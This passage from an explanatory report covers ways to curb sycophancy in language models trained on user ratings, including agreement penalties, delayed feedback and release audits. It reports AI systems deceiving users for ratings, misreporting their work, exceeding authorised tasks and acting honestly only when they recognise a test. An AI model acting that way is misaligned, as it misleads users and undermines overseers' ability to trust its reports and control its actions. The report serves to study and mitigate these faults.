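| Record the origin of training data and test descendants afresh | Proposals, based on research into inherited traits |

Correcting preference data and changing training prompts have also helped in experiments, but safety data and filters were unreliable against models that learned to manipulate simulated users.

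### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. They choose the penalty so that training does not make such agreement more common than it was in the base model.

Its size follows from the earlier formula for training against a reward. Let *p* be the share of the base model's responses that agree with the mistaken user. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(β*r*) over agreeing responses and *m*₀ the average over correcting ones. Training changes the ratio of agreeing to correcting responses from *p*/(1 − *p*) to

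*p* *m*₁ / ((1 − *p*) *m*₀)

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies *m*₁ by e^(−βλ). The ratio returns to its starting value when e^(−βλ) *m*₁ equals *m*₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training does not increase agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example where every agreeing response scored 0.18 higher, the penalty is 0.18, and agreement stays at 20 per cent instead of rising to 23.0.

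The developer could also stop the rise in agreement by abandoning training on feedback, but would lose everything else the model learns from the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is the smallest sufficient correction, in the sense that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, it produces the one with the lowest KL divergence from the model that training without the penalty would have produced.

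This is because the divergence has two parts, one from changing the balance between agreeing and correcting responses, and one from changing the relative probabilities of responses within each group. A uniform penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group, so the second part is zero. It moves the balance only back to the base model's rate, which keeps the first part as small as the constraint allows. A model that has learned to write clearer corrections will therefore keep writing them.

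The right penalty depends on the optimisation strength, β. In the example where 1 per cent of corrections were outstanding, agreeing responses scored 0.95 higher on average than corrections. The formula gives a penalty of 0.79 at β = 0.5 and 0.09 at β = 1. At β = 2 it gives zero, because the outstanding corrections already make agreement rarer.

The minimal penalty also does not reduce the sycophancy that the base model already has, which could be most of the total, as it was in the models that Yang and colleagues tested. A developer who wants less sycophancy must set a higher penalty. At β = 1, reducing agreement from 20 to 10 per cent would take a penalty of 0.99 instead of 0.18.

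Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt takes too much computation at scale and may not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty holds only the average rate of agreement constant. Suppose agreement starts at 20 per cent on every prompt, and the reward favours it by 0.4 on half the prompts and not at all on the rest. At β = 1, a single penalty of 0.21 keeps the average at 20 per cent, but agreement rises to 23.2 per cent on the first half and falls to 16.8 per cent on the other.

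The main extra work is building a program that detects agreement during training. It could be an LLM judge, a small classifier or a linear probe, which is a simple formula that estimates a property from the model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs and that a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. Training may then favour answers that the detector misclassifies.

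Suppose that, in the approval example, the penalty exactly cancels users' preference for agreement, but the detector misses a fifth of agreeing responses because they agree only through selective emphasis. After ten rounds, agreement would reach 34 per cent instead of 61. The detector would miss about three fifths of it, so its count would fall even though agreement had risen.

The approach has some experimental support. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the minimal penalty, so their work doesn't show whether that penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

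### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Besides using a penalty to correct ratings, a developer can ask for the ratings later, once people have seen the results of the advice. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict those results, and the advice affects that prediction, so a model can earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a chatbot. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then rates the whole exchange. The second model does not see what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by influencing the predictions, though they may still be inaccurate.

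The main experiment was a simulated shop. The chatbot had the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes, and generated 10,000 comparisons for training.

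When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome said that none of the televisions did, and both satisfaction and utility rose with this training. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and advised on online courses.

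The researchers then recruited 200 people online to try two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
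|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their first, immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, with the one that misled its customers slightly ahead. Their second ratings differed clearly. Across individual purchases from the first chatbot, the immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with utility (*p* = 0.47).

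This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters for purchases, where the result is clear and soon known. It is weaker evidence about other advice, because a language model supplied the training feedback, the participants had assigned requirements, and there were only ten scenarios. Training in the shop did carry over slightly to a general sycophancy test, on which lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on delayed feedback.

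The method can also miss harm that leaves no visible outcome. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable could have kept its good rating. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly avoided poor ratings by talking users out of booking. The simulator would have to predict how another person reacts over weeks to assess advice about a quarrel. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need a more adaptive simulation.

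Running the simulator takes extra compute for every training example. Asking real users again after a week avoids the simulator's errors, but it slows training and some users won't answer.

### Letting behaviour block a release

If training still produces an unwanted trait, the developer can decide not to release the model. When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence came from indirect measures or expert impressions and A/B tests looked good.

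OpenAI also planned several smaller changes. It would give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had promised more ways for users to give feedback before deployment. Volunteers may like flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did, so more user feedback could repeat the original mistake. The commitment to block a launch despite good ratings addresses that mistake more directly.

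On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The model had been due in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

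According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. This could be a case of trait hitchhiking, because a reward for finishing tasks may favour an agent that treats a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI had not established the cause when it made the decision.

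By shelving the model, OpenAI selected against unwanted traits, rejecting a more capable candidate because of them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Any tendency that came from the base model would therefore remain in those versions unless the new training removed it.

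The evidence on later models is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same series, in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

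OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how far OpenAI reduced the fault after rejecting GPT-6.1.

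### Why a reused test becomes weaker

A release test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose models, partly because a model can pass by luck. Suppose a company will release a version only if it agrees with mistaken users on at most 10 per cent of 200 test prompts, and every version it builds has a true rate of 12 per cent. Each version has about a 23 per cent chance of passing. If the company tries ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 92 per cent, although none of them meets the standard. With 2,000 prompts, the chance that at least one of the ten passes would be about 3 per cent.

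A longer test doesn't help if developers adjust the model in response to the prompts it failed. If the test includes mistaken prices but not mistaken legal deadlines, the model may learn to correct the prices and still confirm the deadlines. The score then measures how well the developers have fixed known failures.

Repeated testing can also favour models that behave well only in tests. OpenAI reports in its summary that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it was being tested, than GPT-6 Astra. If some versions are honest only when they recognise a test, rejecting every version that fails will make them more common among those that remain. thezvi argues that similar scores from a newer model may therefore hide a decline. This is plausible, but signs of awareness alone do not show that it changed the scores.

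A developer can limit these problems by using one set of prompts during development and holding back another until the final decision. After that decision, the held-back prompts are added to the development set and someone writes new ones. The developer also needs a good evaluator, since changing the tests alone made the outcome worse in Eicher's simulation.

Having outsiders run some of the tests also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. An outside test stops being an independent check if the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to pass it.

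### Changing routing and reuse

A release test covers one model, so a company with several models also has to control how much traffic each receives. It could assign a small share of messages at random among all eligible models. The router built by Wei and colleagues tries models at random only during training, when they also reward it for spreading its choices across models. They list epsilon-greedy, which picks a random option with a small fixed probability, as an alternative training method.

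Suppose a router sends every message to model A, which agrees with 30 per cent of mistaken users, and none to model B, which agrees with 10 per cent. If the company reserves 5 per cent of messages and splits them equally between the two models, B gets 2.5 per cent of traffic. The overall rate of agreement falls only from 30 to 29.5 per cent, and average approval drops by 0.05 points. But after about 2,400 messages from mistaken users, the company will have 60 responses from B, which is enough to see that B agrees much less often.

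The company could use this information to exclude any model that agrees with more than 15 per cent of mistaken users. Those users would then all get B, which would agree with 10 per cent of them, and approval would fall by two points. A test needs about 360 responses to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that B is below the threshold. The company could still use A for coding or translation if the router can reliably recognise messages from mistaken users. Where it can't, A will continue to answer some of them. A model that passes the test can also get worse at its next update, so each pass should apply to a single version.

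Developers who reuse training examples or skills (saved instructions or scripts for agents) need records of where they came from. For each one, the developer could store which model and version wrote it, what instructions that model had, and who or what selected it. Blank and colleagues traced a rise in OLMo-3-7B's sycophancy to the pair of models that wrote much of its preference data. With these records, a developer could find every example from that pair and train without those examples.

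Such records take little storage but are easy to lose when people copy data between projects, and text from the web usually has none. They also show only where a trait might have come from. A developer still has to test each descendant from the beginning, because models built from the same base can differ in which questions make them give in.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company has begun to train its bookkeeping assistant on responses that users rated with a thumbs-up, and wants to know whether this makes the assistant confirm more mistakes. The results below are invented, but a real audit would have the same sample sizes and intervals.

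The team first defines the trait as the share of responses to a user's checkable mistake that endorse the mistake or build on it without correcting it. It also decides in advance how to count unclear cases, so that a response that ignores the error, for instance, counts as confirming it if the final figure is wrong. The team then compares the new model with the last version from before the new training.

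Next, the team sets the release rule. A new version passes only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the rise in how often it confirms mistakes, compared with the reference, is below five percentage points. If both versions get the same 1,100 distinct prompts and the reference rate is about 20 per cent, a version that is no worse will pass 83 per cent of the time, and one that is five points worse will pass 2.5 per cent of the time.

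Before training, the team checks the approval signal by taking from its logs 390 responses that confirmed a mistake and 390 that corrected one. Users approved 60 per cent of the confirmations and 50 per cent of the corrections, the same rates as in the earlier approval example. At those rates, one round of selection should raise the share of confirmations from 20 to 23.1 per cent.

The team then trains two versions of the model, one on approved responses and the other on the same number of randomly chosen responses. Training the second version is the most expensive part of the audit, but it separates the effect of users' choices from other effects of training. An LLM judge grades the answers.

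| Version | Prompts and marker | Confirms the mistake | Change from reference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Development set, LLM judge | 20.0% | – |
| Trained on random responses | Development set, LLM judge | 20.5% | +0.5 (−2.9 to +3.8) |
| Trained on approved responses | Development set, LLM judge | 26.0% | +6.0 (+2.5 to +9.5) |
| Approved responses, with penalty | Development set, LLM judge | 17.0% | −3.0 (−6.2 to +0.2) |
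| Reference | Sealed set, bookkeepers | 20.2% | – |
| Approved responses, with penalty | Sealed set, bookkeepers | 21.2% | +1.0 (−2.4 to +4.4) |

The version trained on approved responses fails, while the version trained on random ones stays close to the reference, so users' approval accounts for most of the rise. The team adds an agreement penalty, using the LLM judge to detect agreement, and trains again. Confirmations fall to 17 per cent on the development prompts.

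The team can't base the release decision on that figure, because the same judge supplied the penalty and the team has already used these prompts to reject a version. The team opens a sealed set of 1,100 new prompts. Bookkeepers who didn't help train the model or choose the version mark the answers, without knowing which version wrote them. At a minute per answer, marking 2,200 answers takes about 37 hours. In their marking, the new version confirms 21.2 per cent of mistakes, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to the judge or to the development prompts. The interval is still below five points, so the version passes.

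A penalty might also make the assistant argue with users who are right, so the team tests both versions on about 330 prompts in which the user is correct. That is enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in unjustified corrections from 3 to 8 per cent.

The team may end a test early to reject a version but never to approve one. If it could approve as soon as the running result looked good, a bad version would have many chances to pass. A version that fails goes back for changes, and the next attempt needs new sealed prompts. After three failures, the company keeps the reference version and reconsiders its use of thumbs-up ratings. Allowing three attempts raises the chance that a version five points worse gets through from 2.5 to 7.3 per cent.

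Once the new version is in use, the team applies the same definition to a sample of real conversations, which the model is less likely to treat as a test. The team repeats the sealed test after the next update, counting any change to the router, the memory or the base model as an update, and compares the result with the original reference. If the company starts updating the model every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, bookkeepers cannot mark 2,200 answers each time. The LLM judge could then check every update, while the bookkeepers run a sealed test once a week.
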